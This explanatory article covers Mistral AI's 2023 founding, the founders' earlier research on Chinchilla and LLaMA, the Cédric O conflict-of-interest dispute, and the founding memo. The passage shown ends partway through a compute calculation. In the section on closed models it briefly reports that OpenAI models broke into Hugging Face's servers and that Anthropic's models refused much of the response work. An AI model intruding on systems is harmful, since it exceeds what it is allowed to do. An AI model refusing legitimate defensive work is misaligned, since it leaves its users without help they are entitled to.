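# The founding of Mistral AI in 2023

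## Who founded Mistral AI, when and why

Mistral AI is a French company based in Paris that develops large language models and sells related software and services. The researchers Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023 after working for the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. Two executives of the French health insurer Alan and a former government minister, all advisers to the company, took shares in it at the start. Mensch, its chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies under oath that Mistral had about 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion by May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

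### Models, weights and tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token a number. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that these numbers run from 0 to 65,000, and that a token can also stand for a few pixels of an image or a very short sound. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could follow.

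Training means doing this over an enormous body of text in which the next token is already known. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm compares them with the real continuations and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, so that the right tokens would have scored a little higher. The "7B" in a name like LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's models, means that the model has about seven billion parameters. A finished model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the sequence and starting again.

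Training compute is the total arithmetic needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so doubling both requires about four times the compute. Training uses large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive to buy or rent, so a new developer needs a lot of money before it has anything to sell.

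A trained model is in effect a large file of weights, and its owner has to decide who gets it. With API access, the owner keeps the file, and customers send text over the internet to the owner's servers and pay by the token. For one of Mistral's models, Mensch quoted €1 per million tokens sent and €3 per million tokens generated. The owner can change the model, raise the price or cut a customer off. With open weights, the owner publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it, within the terms of the licence. Mensch and many others call such models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private.

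In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, an interview from about 2024, Mensch said that Mistral also licensed the weights of its commercial models to paying customers, who could alter them and run them on their own servers.

### How two plans became one company

In the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve began telling French computer scientists and investors that Europe was about to miss out on AI as it had on the internet. He was then running Alan, the insurer he had co-founded. He also took a two-page document to Xavier Niel, a telecoms billionaire who had invested in Alan. It argued for an AI non-profit backed by the French state. This account comes from *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive*, a January 2025 Bloomberg article published in Fortune, for which the reporters spoke to both men.

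The three researchers had long had the idea of starting a company, by Mensch's account. He told McKinsey that they had known each other for about ten years, since they were students. Mensch worked on deep learning at Google DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix worked on it at Meta (the next section covers their research there). When Samuelian-Werve joined the researchers, the group dropped the non-profit.

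Fortune gives no reason for the change, but a likely one is speed. Mensch has since said he wanted to hire a good team from the first day and catch up with developers who had started earlier. A company can sell shares to pay for that, whereas a state-backed institute would probably have had to wait for a public budget. Samuelian-Werve still had his original worry about Europe after the change of legal form, and in 2025 he was still describing Mistral as strategically important to the continent.

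Sources disagree about the founding date. Mensch, the chief executive, testified that he and his co-founders founded Mistral on 28 April 2023. École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023), a news item from the engineering school where two of them studied, gives February. But the same item, dated 10 December, also says that Mistral had launched eight months earlier, which points to April. Mensch's statement was sworn and names the day, so 28 April is the more reliable date. February may be when the founders committed to the project, though that is a guess.

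Accounts also differ on who studied where. École Polytechnique lists Mensch and Lample in its 2011 intake but places Lacroix at the École Normale Supérieure, another elite Paris school. A school has good reason to claim a successful founder as a graduate, so Polytechnique's omission of Lacroix is some evidence that he didn't study there.

The dates when the three left their employers are known only roughly. Mensch told McKinsey in about 2024 that he had left DeepMind about a year earlier, after two and a half years there, which puts his departure around the spring of 2023. Lample and Lacroix probably left Meta between February 2023, when Meta unveiled LLaMA, the language model Lample helped to create, and the end of April, by which time the two had a company of their own.

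### Why they did it

Mensch has explained the decision several times, with changing emphasis. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, the investor Elad Gil asked him in 2024 why they started the company, and he talked about timing. He said the three had long thought about starting something and had been "waiting for the hour", which came with GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. They saw that they could set up quickly and hire well. He gave McKinsey a similar answer around the same time, but also mentioned France. He said generative AI was accelerating, the three knew each other well, and they saw an opportunity to build a company there that could produce state-of-the-art models.

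Two years later, Mensch gave political as well as commercial reasons for founding Mistral. He told the Assemblée nationale that the three founders had become convinced, while working for the large American companies, that an oligopoly was forming, and had created Mistral to counter it. He described open models as part of their method, a way to decentralise the technology and displace established players. He also said they had sensed that generative AI would reshuffle the market for digital services.

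The two versions are compatible, since a market that a few companies are about to lock up is also an opportunity for whoever gets in early. However, in 2026 Mensch was speaking to deputies worried about French dependence on American technology, and at the same hearing he asked for European public purchasing to support research and development in Europe. He was under oath, which gives weight to his date but much less to his account of motive, since he was recalling it three years later and had an interest in how the story sounds.

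None of these statements dates from 2023. The memo the founders wrote that spring to raise money from investors is better evidence of whether they worried about an oligopoly from the beginning. Concern for Europe's position goes back earlier, to Samuelian-Werve's talks in 2022, although the public account of those talks dates from 2025.

### The six people in the founding team

The founding memo lists six people. Three left research jobs to run the company. The other three had other occupations but advised the company and held shares in it.

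| Person | Background | Part in Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Mensch | Researcher at Google DeepMind | Chief executive |
| Guillaume Lample | Researcher at Meta | Scientific director |
| Timothée Lacroix | Researcher at Meta | Technical director |
| Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve | Co-founder and head of Alan | Adviser, shareholder, board member |
| Charles Gorintin | Co-founder of Alan | Adviser, shareholder |
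| Cédric O | Minister for digital affairs until May 2022 | Adviser on public affairs until February 2024, shareholder |

People use the word "co-founder" loosely when describing Mistral. Mensch, under oath, named only Lample and Lacroix as his co-founders. A day later, O told the same inquiry under oath that he had co-founded Mistral. He is listed as a "non-executive co-founder" in his biography at the Prairie Institute, a French AI research institute. Samuelian-Werve uses the title "co-founding advisor".

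Among the advisers, Samuelian-Werve at least was closely involved. Fortune describes him as the company's chief strategist in all but name. He met Mensch every week to discuss financing, costs and hiring, and claimed credit for bringing in a large majority of Mistral's backers. Alan also became a shareholder and leased Mistral its first office, in the insurer's headquarters building. But Samuelian-Werve had a full-time job elsewhere, and only the researchers could train a model.

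### The dispute over Cédric O

Cédric O advised the French president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 and became secretary of state for digital affairs in March 2019. He left the government in May 2022. That July he set up a consulting firm, Nopeunteo, with himself as sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. He became a Mistral shareholder through Nopeunteo in April 2023, eleven months after leaving office. Philippe Latombe, the deputy who chaired the inquiry, set out these facts at O's hearing on 13 May 2026, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). Latombe did not give the size of the stake.

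His role drew attention mainly because in 2023 Mistral publicly opposed parts of the EU's AI Act, which had come under discussion while O was a minister. The state investment bank Bpifrance also bought into Mistral's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential, which Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* called all the more worrying given O's reported shareholding. O also belonged to the national committee of experts on AI, according to his Prairie Institute biography.

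Under France's penal code, former ministers can face up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine if they work for, advise or invest in a private company that they supervised, contracted with or helped to take decisions about as ministers in the preceding three years. For three years after leaving office, they must also ask the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which polices conflicts of interest, to approve any paid activity in a business. It can refuse, or approve with conditions.

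O asked it about his consulting business as he left office. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) approved the plan and attached conditions:

- He could not invest in, work for or advise any company about which he had taken the kinds of official action covered by the penal code.
- Until 20 May 2025 he could not work for, or lobby, the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs. For the public accounts ministry the limit was 6 July 2023.
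- He could not lobby serving ministers who had been in government with him, or former ministerial staff still in public posts, for three years after they had stopped working together.

The authority also suggested, but did not require, that O consult it before taking a digital company as a client or buying a stake in one. It reminded him that he would need to submit a new request for any new professional activity within the three years.

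Mistral did not exist while O was a minister, so he could hardly have supervised it or signed a contract with it. HATVP reasoned the same way about the consulting firm O had yet to create. The lobbying conditions are a bigger problem for him, because his ten months as Mistral's public-affairs adviser fell entirely within the restricted period. The conditions cover French ministries, ministers and their staff but do not mention the EU institutions, so O could lobby for Mistral in Brussels but not at his former ministry. Settling the matter would require knowing whether he kept to those conditions and whether he consulted HATVP before taking the stake.

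Electron Libre reported that the authority confirmed it had opened a file on O. The authority does not appear to have published an outcome. In 2024 it approved two of his other projects, a seat on the board of the digital-services company Solocal in HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) and a new education business in HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024), both with similar limits on lobbying. Neither opinion mentions Mistral, so neither can be treated as a decision on it.

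The question came up again in February 2026, when Latombe questioned Jean Maïa, the authority's president, about decisions that might have seemed too permissive. Latombe cited a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied the European institutions for it. He named nobody, but the description fits O. Maïa replied, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its own conditions, and that a new plan of checks was meant to strengthen its ability to do so. He made this admission about enforcement without finding that O had broken any rule.

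*Portes tournantes*, a report by the French corporate watchdog Observatoire des multinationales on moves between government and business, cites O as a lobbyist for Mistral who was also an investor in it. It notes that the authority had refused to let him join the IT company Atos because the administration he had run had supported that company. The report argues more generally that smaller competitors and citizens' groups cannot afford the contacts and inside knowledge of the rules that a business buys when it hires a former minister.

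Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, put it to O that his position on the AI Act had changed between his time in government and his work for Mistral. He told the Assemblée nationale that it had not changed one iota and offered to send her quotations to prove it. He said the provisions he objected to had entered the text only in September 2023, more than a year after he left office. If the quotations support him, they would rebut the charge that Mistral changed his mind, but not the watchdog's complaint, which is about access and would apply equally to a former minister whose views had never changed. Nobody at the hearing asked him about the HATVP file.

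## What the founders had learned at DeepMind and Meta

### Their earlier research

Arthur Mensch did his doctorate at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, on statistical methods for brain scans. The datasets were too big for the usual software. One of his supervisors, Thirion (2018), described a collection of two million images with 200,000 points in each, and Mensch's method for processing such data in small batches of images and points. In *Learning Neural Representations of Human Cognition across Many fMRI Studies*, Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to combine many brain-imaging studies in one model. Mensch joined DeepMind in Paris in late 2020 and worked on language models.

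Guillaume Lample studied at Carnegie Mellon University and then did a doctorate split between Facebook, now Meta, and a Paris university, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Lample*, a profile on a French AI news site. Much of his work at Meta involved translation in a broad sense. ML Anthology's *Lample, Guillaume* lists papers on learning to translate without examples of translated sentences (2018), training a single language model in several languages (2019) and converting code between programming languages (2020). He also trained neural networks to do symbolic mathematics.

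Timothée Lacroix built research software and wrote papers. His publications, listed in dblp's *Timothée Lacroix*, start with a library for experiments on strategy games (2016) and include a system for handling very large graphs (2019). His 2020 thesis was about knowledge bases, which store facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski, 2018) treated the triples as entries in a three-dimensional table and predicted the missing ones.

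In May 2022 Lample and Lacroix published a paper on a system for proving mathematical theorems. Six of the paper's eight authors were also among LLaMA's 14 authors nine months later, which means much of the LLaMA team had already worked together before training a large language model.

### Chinchilla and the division of a training budget

A developer usually knows in advance how much compute it will have for training, because it knows how many processors it has and for how long. It can use that compute to train a bigger model or to train on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) investigates the best split between the two. Mensch was one of the study's four lead contributors. The study is usually called Chinchilla, after the model DeepMind trained to test the answer.

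The standard advice at the time came from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much training text. Developers accordingly built larger models but kept training them on around 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the earlier study had underestimated how well short training runs work. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, and developers lower it gradually during training. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model, so it measured short runs before the learning rate had fully come down. A model predicts worse at that point than it would at the end of a shorter schedule. Most of the models in the 2020 study were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

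DeepMind trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. (It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.) They then estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
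2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Very small models lacked capacity and very large ones saw too little text, so the best size lay in between.
3. They fitted a formula to the results of both sets of experiments.

The formula is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

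The compute budget limits how large N and D can be together. Training compute C is approximately 6ND. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating the adjustments to the weights takes about twice as much work, for a total of about six operations per weight. To find the best model for a given budget, one can try different values of N, set D to C/(6N) each time, and see which pair gives the lowest loss.

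All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The first two put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 205 billion tokens.

Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, was a long way from that ratio. The researchers calculated that its budget would have been better spent on a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. Putting both models into the formula shows where the gain comes from:

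| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND), in FLOP | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Making Gopher bigger could never have removed more than 0.052 from its loss, whereas more text could have removed up to 0.251. Chinchilla accepts a slightly higher penalty for size in return for a much lower one for training. (The approximation gives Chinchilla somewhat more compute, but DeepMind treated the two budgets as equal.)

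The seemingly tiny difference in loss came with a clear difference in test scores. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also took about a quarter as much computation to run. Chinchilla's MMLU score was a record in 2022, though by 2026 the leading models scored so high that the test hardly separated them.

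Some of the improvement may have come from DeepMind's other changes. It used a different algorithm to adjust the weights and stored them at higher precision, and these changes helped in its small-scale tests. Chinchilla and Gopher were also the only comparable runs at that size. However, the smaller experiments support the main conclusion. With a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model chosen by DeepMind's method beat a 4.7-billion-parameter one chosen by Kaplan's.

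### What the replication changed

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, checked the third method in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the raw data, so they recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the position and colour of the dots on a chart in DeepMind's paper.

When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got noticeably different values: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They also estimated that DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 training runs to get a margin of error as narrow as the one it reported.

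DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the cause was averaging the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. Rounding in the published paper made the fit even worse.

The mistake affected the formula but not the practical advice. DeepMind's published values imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts both the first two methods and the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The corrected values remove this inconsistency by implying about 20. They still give Chinchilla a lower predicted loss than Gopher (1.97 versus 2.00), although the gap is about half as large as before.

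The best number of tokens per parameter can vary with the quality of the text, though. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which it was lower for higher-quality text.

### LLaMA and the cost of running a model

Chinchilla's rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A model uses about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run. For a company with many users, running a model can cost more than training it. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) therefore argued for training smaller models for longer than the rule recommends.

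Meta trained LLaMA-7B on one trillion tokens, about 140 per parameter, which is seven times the Chinchilla ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 18 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.07 for that larger model and 2.09 for LLaMA-7B. Meta gave up very little accuracy for a model that needs little more than a third as much compute to run. The comparison is rough because the formula describes DeepMind's training text, not Meta's, but Touvron and colleagues found that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

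This is now normal practice. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) credits LLaMA with drawing attention to running costs, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes deliberate overtraining as a way to get small, cheap models. Developers now also use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text, which the Chinchilla formula does not cover. Twenty tokens per parameter is still a useful reference point, but few developers of small models would aim for it.

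LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. About 82% of its training text came from two collections of web pages. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Meta filtered out duplicates and low-quality pages, and trained a classifier to pick out pages similar to those Wikipedia cites.

The largest LLaMA model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, and the final runs for all four models used about 1.8 million GPU-hours. But Meta used the 2,048 GPUs for around five months to develop LLaMA, which would be over 7 million GPU-hours if they ran constantly. Most of the difference presumably went on experiments and runs that Meta didn't publish. Somebody who already knows the results of such experiments can avoid repeating them, and the founders made this a selling point. In their founding memo, *mistral.ai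 strategic memo*, they claimed that their know-how would make training 10 to 100 times more efficient than with public methods.

The main result was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on most benchmarks. It scored 46.9% on MMLU against GPT-3's 43.9%, and did better on five of the seven common-sense tests for which Meta had scores for both models. GPT-3 was not the strongest baseline, since it was nearly three years old and had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Comparing LLaMA-65B with Chinchilla is fairer because the two are similar in size. LLaMA-65B did better on most common-sense tests but scored 63.4% on MMLU, about four points below Chinchilla. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this was because they had used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while other developers had used up to two terabytes of books.

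### The book data and the leak

Some of those books later got Meta into legal trouble. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had used only "publicly available" data, meaning data that people could download, whether or not the copyright holders had agreed. Of the two book collections, the one from Project Gutenberg contains works in the public domain, but Books3 contained many books still under copyright.

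In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, a group of writers sued Meta in a federal court in California for using their books to train its models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. He said that the writers had made the wrong arguments and that his decision did not make such training lawful in general. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

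Meta released LLaMA's weights in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. In early March the weights leaked, and anybody could download them. Lightspeed's *Building With Mistral* (2023), a post by the lead investor in Mistral's first funding round, credits the leak with setting off a wave of enthusiasm for open-source models. Businesses still had no right to use LLaMA in their products, which left an opening for a company that could offer a similar model under a more permissive licence.

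### RETRO and Flamingo

Mensch also worked on RETRO at DeepMind. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model searches a database of two trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it is processing and uses them to predict what comes next. With 25 times fewer parameters, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection of texts. The founders' early plans for Mistral included using retrieval to give a model access to a customer's own documents.

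Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) introduced Flamingo, which connects a vision model to a Chinchilla text model so that it can answer questions about images and video. They left both existing models unchanged and trained new layers to link them, inserting some between the layers of the text model. This requires access to the weights, so the founders cited Flamingo as an example of what customers couldn't build with a model available only through an API.

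### Do the memo's credits hold up?

Mistral AI's memo presents the founders as leaders of all four projects. The papers support some of this:

| Credit in the memo | Position in the paper |
|---|---|
| Mensch, "lead author" of Chinchilla | Third of 22 authors, one of four equal lead contributors |
| Mensch, "lead author" of RETRO | Second of 28 authors, with the same mark beside his name as three others |
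| Mensch, "lead author" of Flamingo | Eighth of 27 authors, in the second group of equal contributors |
| Lample, "Lead Llama" | Last of 14 authors, one of five contacts for correspondence |
| Lacroix, "Tech lead of Llama" | Sixth of 14 authors, not a contact for correspondence |

Calling Mensch a "lead author" is fair for Chinchilla and RETRO if the term means one of several. It exaggerates his role in Flamingo, because five other people form the first group of contributors. Lightspeed more carefully called him a "lead contributor" to all three projects, although even that is generous for Flamingo.

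Lample's credit is plausible. He was the paper's last author, a position that in machine learning often goes to the senior researcher on a project, and he was also a contact for the paper. But Edouard Grave, another senior author, was a contact too, so Lample may have shared the lead.

Lacroix's credit as technical lead, the person who organises the engineering, is harder to check because the LLaMA paper does not list each author's contribution. His background in research software fits the role, and Lightspeed wrote that Lample had led LLaMA's development "along with Timothée". However, Lightspeed had just invested in the company and may have been repeating what the founders had told it. Neither man is listed as an author of *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which presented LLaMA's successor that July, after both had left Meta.

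## The founding memo and its argument to investors

In spring 2023 the founders described their plans to investors in a seven-page document headed "mistral.ai strategic memo". It became public on 21 June, when the startup news site Sifted printed it in full. *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* (Smith and Lewin, 2023) describes it as looking more like a Google doc than the polished slides startups usually show investors. The memo is undated, but it mentions Italy's ban on ChatGPT "as of April 2023", so the founders must have finished it that month or later.

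Mensch later testified that the founders were worried about an oligopoly in 2023, and Mistral AI's memo confirms this. They gave the subject its own section and wrote that OpenAI seemed to want hegemony over the market. They argued to investors that most of the value in generative AI would lie in the models, that very few people could build them, that closed models suited businesses badly, and that Europe had no serious competitor.

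### Would the models hold most of the value?

The founders expected the market for generative AI to grow from 10 billion in 2022 to 110 billion in 2030, or 35% a year. The Decoder, an AI news site, traced the forecast to the market research firm Grand View Research. Dozens of startups were appearing every month to build products on top of other companies' models. The founders thought the models would be worth more than these products because models were harder to make. Building one required thousands of powerful machines, trillions of words of good text and an experienced team.

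These barriers protect a developer's income only if the companies that get past them want to make money from models. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, came to doubt that they did. According to Sifted (2024), he told a conference that the technology giants used language models to strengthen their other products and didn't need a return on the models themselves. A startup has no other products to pay for its training runs.

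In September 2026 Paul Murphy, who backed Mistral for Lightspeed and was the first investor on its board, also predicted that pre-trained models would increasingly become commodities, with more of the value in fine-tuning, reasoning and applications (Butcher 2026, *Mistral’s first investor says it is “uniquely positioned” as a Western counterpart*). By then Mistral had begun hosting other developers' open models, including Chinese ones. Murphy has an interest in this view because it makes Mistral's lag behind the best American models look like a choice.

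However, recent test results partly support him. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that two open-weight models, Mistral's Large 4 and the Chinese GLM-5.3, tied at 41% on a test of coding agents in October 2026. Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 got 60.9%. Customers who can download two equally good models have little reason to pay much for either, but they may well pay for a clearly better one. The founders' premise has therefore held up better for the leading closed models than for the open ones Mistral releases. Fine-tuning and training for reasoning are also part of making a model, so Murphy's prediction is worst for pre-training, which the founders knew best.

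### How scarce was the expertise?

The founders wrote that the researchers in a few small teams were "the limiting factor" for new companies in the field. One investor told Smith and Lewin that this scarcity was a key reason for backing Mistral. Murphy told Butcher that Lightspeed decided within hours, because of the founders' backgrounds, and did the deal in two days.

Others thought investors had lost their judgement. Smith and Lewin reported that some compared the deal to the funding of inexperienced founders of fast grocery-delivery companies in 2021 and of metaverse startups in 2022. Every's *Mistral AI Memo Review* called the deal "nuts", but also a risk-adjusted bet by smart people. The grocery comparison is unfair to the founders, who had already trained the kind of model they wanted to sell. It is a fairer criticism of the investors, because two days is very little time to check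 technical claims and the memo has no revenue forecast or budget.

The expertise did not stay scarce for long. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold about half its estimate of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4. The models came from about a dozen developers, most of them very large or very well funded. Two were Mistral's, so the founders were right that their own team could work at this scale.

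### What was wrong with closed models?

OpenAI and its main competitors kept their weights secret and sold API access. The founders had four objections to this on behalf of business customers:

- Customers had to send valuable and sensitive data to a model they could not see, usually in a public cloud.
- Nobody outside the developer could inspect the model or find out what text it had learned from. The founders blamed secrecy about training data for the Italian ban.
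- Customers received only the model's output, so they could not connect its inner layers to databases, images or sound, as DeepMind had done with Flamingo.
- Personal data sent abroad could come under foreign law.

They wrongly predicted that secrecy would "dramatically reduce" their competitors' reach. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing its closed Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most customers evidently cared more about quality and convenience than about these objections. But some businesses do worry about control. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and regulated industries.

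The US government gave them a reason to worry on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models, even if that person worked for Anthropic, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the order had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and that it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in order to comply. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to DW, the German broadcaster. Mensch called the episode "a validation" of Mistral's warnings to its customers in an interview for Nolan (2026), *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*

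The episode is good evidence that customers can lose access to a closed model overnight. It is weaker evidence for the memo's argument, because the founders had warned about foreign law reaching a customer's data, not about a foreign government switching off the model. American customers also lost access, so buying from a domestic supplier did not protect them, but having the weights would have. Stock told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access".

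Open-weight models can also come from outside Europe, though. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reported that Hugging Face's team tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Mistral's founders planned to rent American chips from large cloud companies. In August 2026, Nolan found that Mistral still relied to some extent on US technology for both chips and cloud computing. A ban on chip exports could delay Mistral's next model, but customers would still have any model they had already downloaded.

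### Did Europe have a serious contender?

The founders wrote that all the major AI developers were in the United States and that Europe had yet to produce a serious contender. DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google. They did not mention Aleph Alpha, a German company that, as The Decoder pointed out in June 2023, already had several language models on the market. Aleph Alpha released its Luminous model, which handled text and images in five languages, in April 2022, a year before the founders set up Mistral (Bergen, 2024, *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*).

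Aleph Alpha was making much the same pitch. In February 2023 Andrulis told Sifted that many strong companies did not want to depend on Microsoft or Google. Silicon Republic's *Aleph Alpha, Europe’s answer to OpenAI, just raised half a billion* (2023) reported that the company raised over $500 million in November while promising "explainable and trustworthy" AI for businesses and governments.

Bergen found that only €110 million of that sum was equity, while €300 million was a ten-year research grant and the rest was guaranteed revenue from the investors. Aleph Alpha had forecast €5.9 million in sales for 2023 but made just under €1 million. In 2024 it stopped trying to outperform OpenAI's and Meta's models and concentrated on software that helps organisations use AI from any supplier. "Just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. Deutscher (2026)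 reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* that Aleph Alpha signed an agreement in September 2026 to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere and take Cohere's name.

By January 2025, Samuelian-Werve was describing Mistral as "even more alone in Europe" than before, Fortune reported. Later events thus proved the founders more or less right to have been dismissive of Aleph Alpha in 2023.

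Aleph Alpha's experience also suggests that European independence was not enough to sell a model. Its Luminous model went without notable updates while Mistral released one model after another, and people close to Aleph Alpha also blamed slow decisions. Aleph Alpha did 90 to 95% of its business in Germany, while Mistral's founders wanted to specialise in Europe only as "a first step". By 2026 about 40% of Mistral's revenue came from outside Europe. When the German state of Baden-Württemberg bought an AI system for its officials from Aleph Alpha, part of it ran on a Mistral model.

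### The plan for making money

The founders called their strategy "counter-positioning", which means choosing a position that established competitors would find hard to copy. They planned to release some models under a permissive licence, which lets anyone use and change them, including commercially. They expected this to attract researchers, developers and business customers. But they would keep "the strongest and most specialised models" for customers who negotiated access.

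Limited openness was part of the plan from the beginning, and The Decoder noted this as soon as the memo came out. The founders promised all customers access to the weights and architecture of the models they used, even if the public could not download them.

The founders based the rest of their business plan on their complaints about closed models. Mistral would combine text scraped from the web with high-quality text, which it would license with help from early investors who were also content providers. Customers could pay more for a model specialised in a field such as law or finance. The founders planned to build these models partly with retrieval and partly with mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. They also wanted small, efficient models that could run in a private cloud or on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so that customers could keep control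 of sensitive data.

The founders planned to earn income by licensing weights, customising models, working with consulting firms and selling API access. They also promised 1% of their funding to a non-profit foundation for the open-source community, or about €1 million of the first €105 million.

Openness and revenue conflict in several parts of this plan. The free models had to be good enough to attract developers without being so good that businesses stopped paying for the others. Because the founders promised free models "largely above the competition", the paid models would have to be better still, and they would lose much of their value if a competitor released a better open model. Other companies could also run Mistral's permissively licensed models and sell access without paying Mistral. Customers who licensed the reserved models could leak the weights, as had just happened with LLaMA,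 with only a contract to deter them.

The founders also planned to do some of the things they criticised. They intended the API partly as a way to collect data on how customers used the models, and they would collect more through free consumer products. Businesses that objected could run the weights on their own machines, but the API would work much like OpenAI's. Although the founders complained that competitors hid their training data, they did not promise to publish Mistral's.

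Mistral now goes further than the memo on its best models. When it released the weights of Large 4 in October 2026, it said it was committed to building the world's most capable models and "releasing them openly". But before the release, Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the weights would come under a custom Mistral licence. Such a licence can restrict commercial use, so a company that publishes its best weights may still be able to charge businesses for using them.

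### What the planned computers could train

The founders planned to reserve 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips from September 2023 and wanted to rent computing capacity for a full year. A rough calculation shows what that could produce in 90 days:

1. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. In practice the chips spend some of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and Epoch AI puts typical use in large training runs at 30 to 50% of the maximum. A reasonable assumption is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip.
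2. All 1,536 chips together would then perform 6.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, which gives a total of 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
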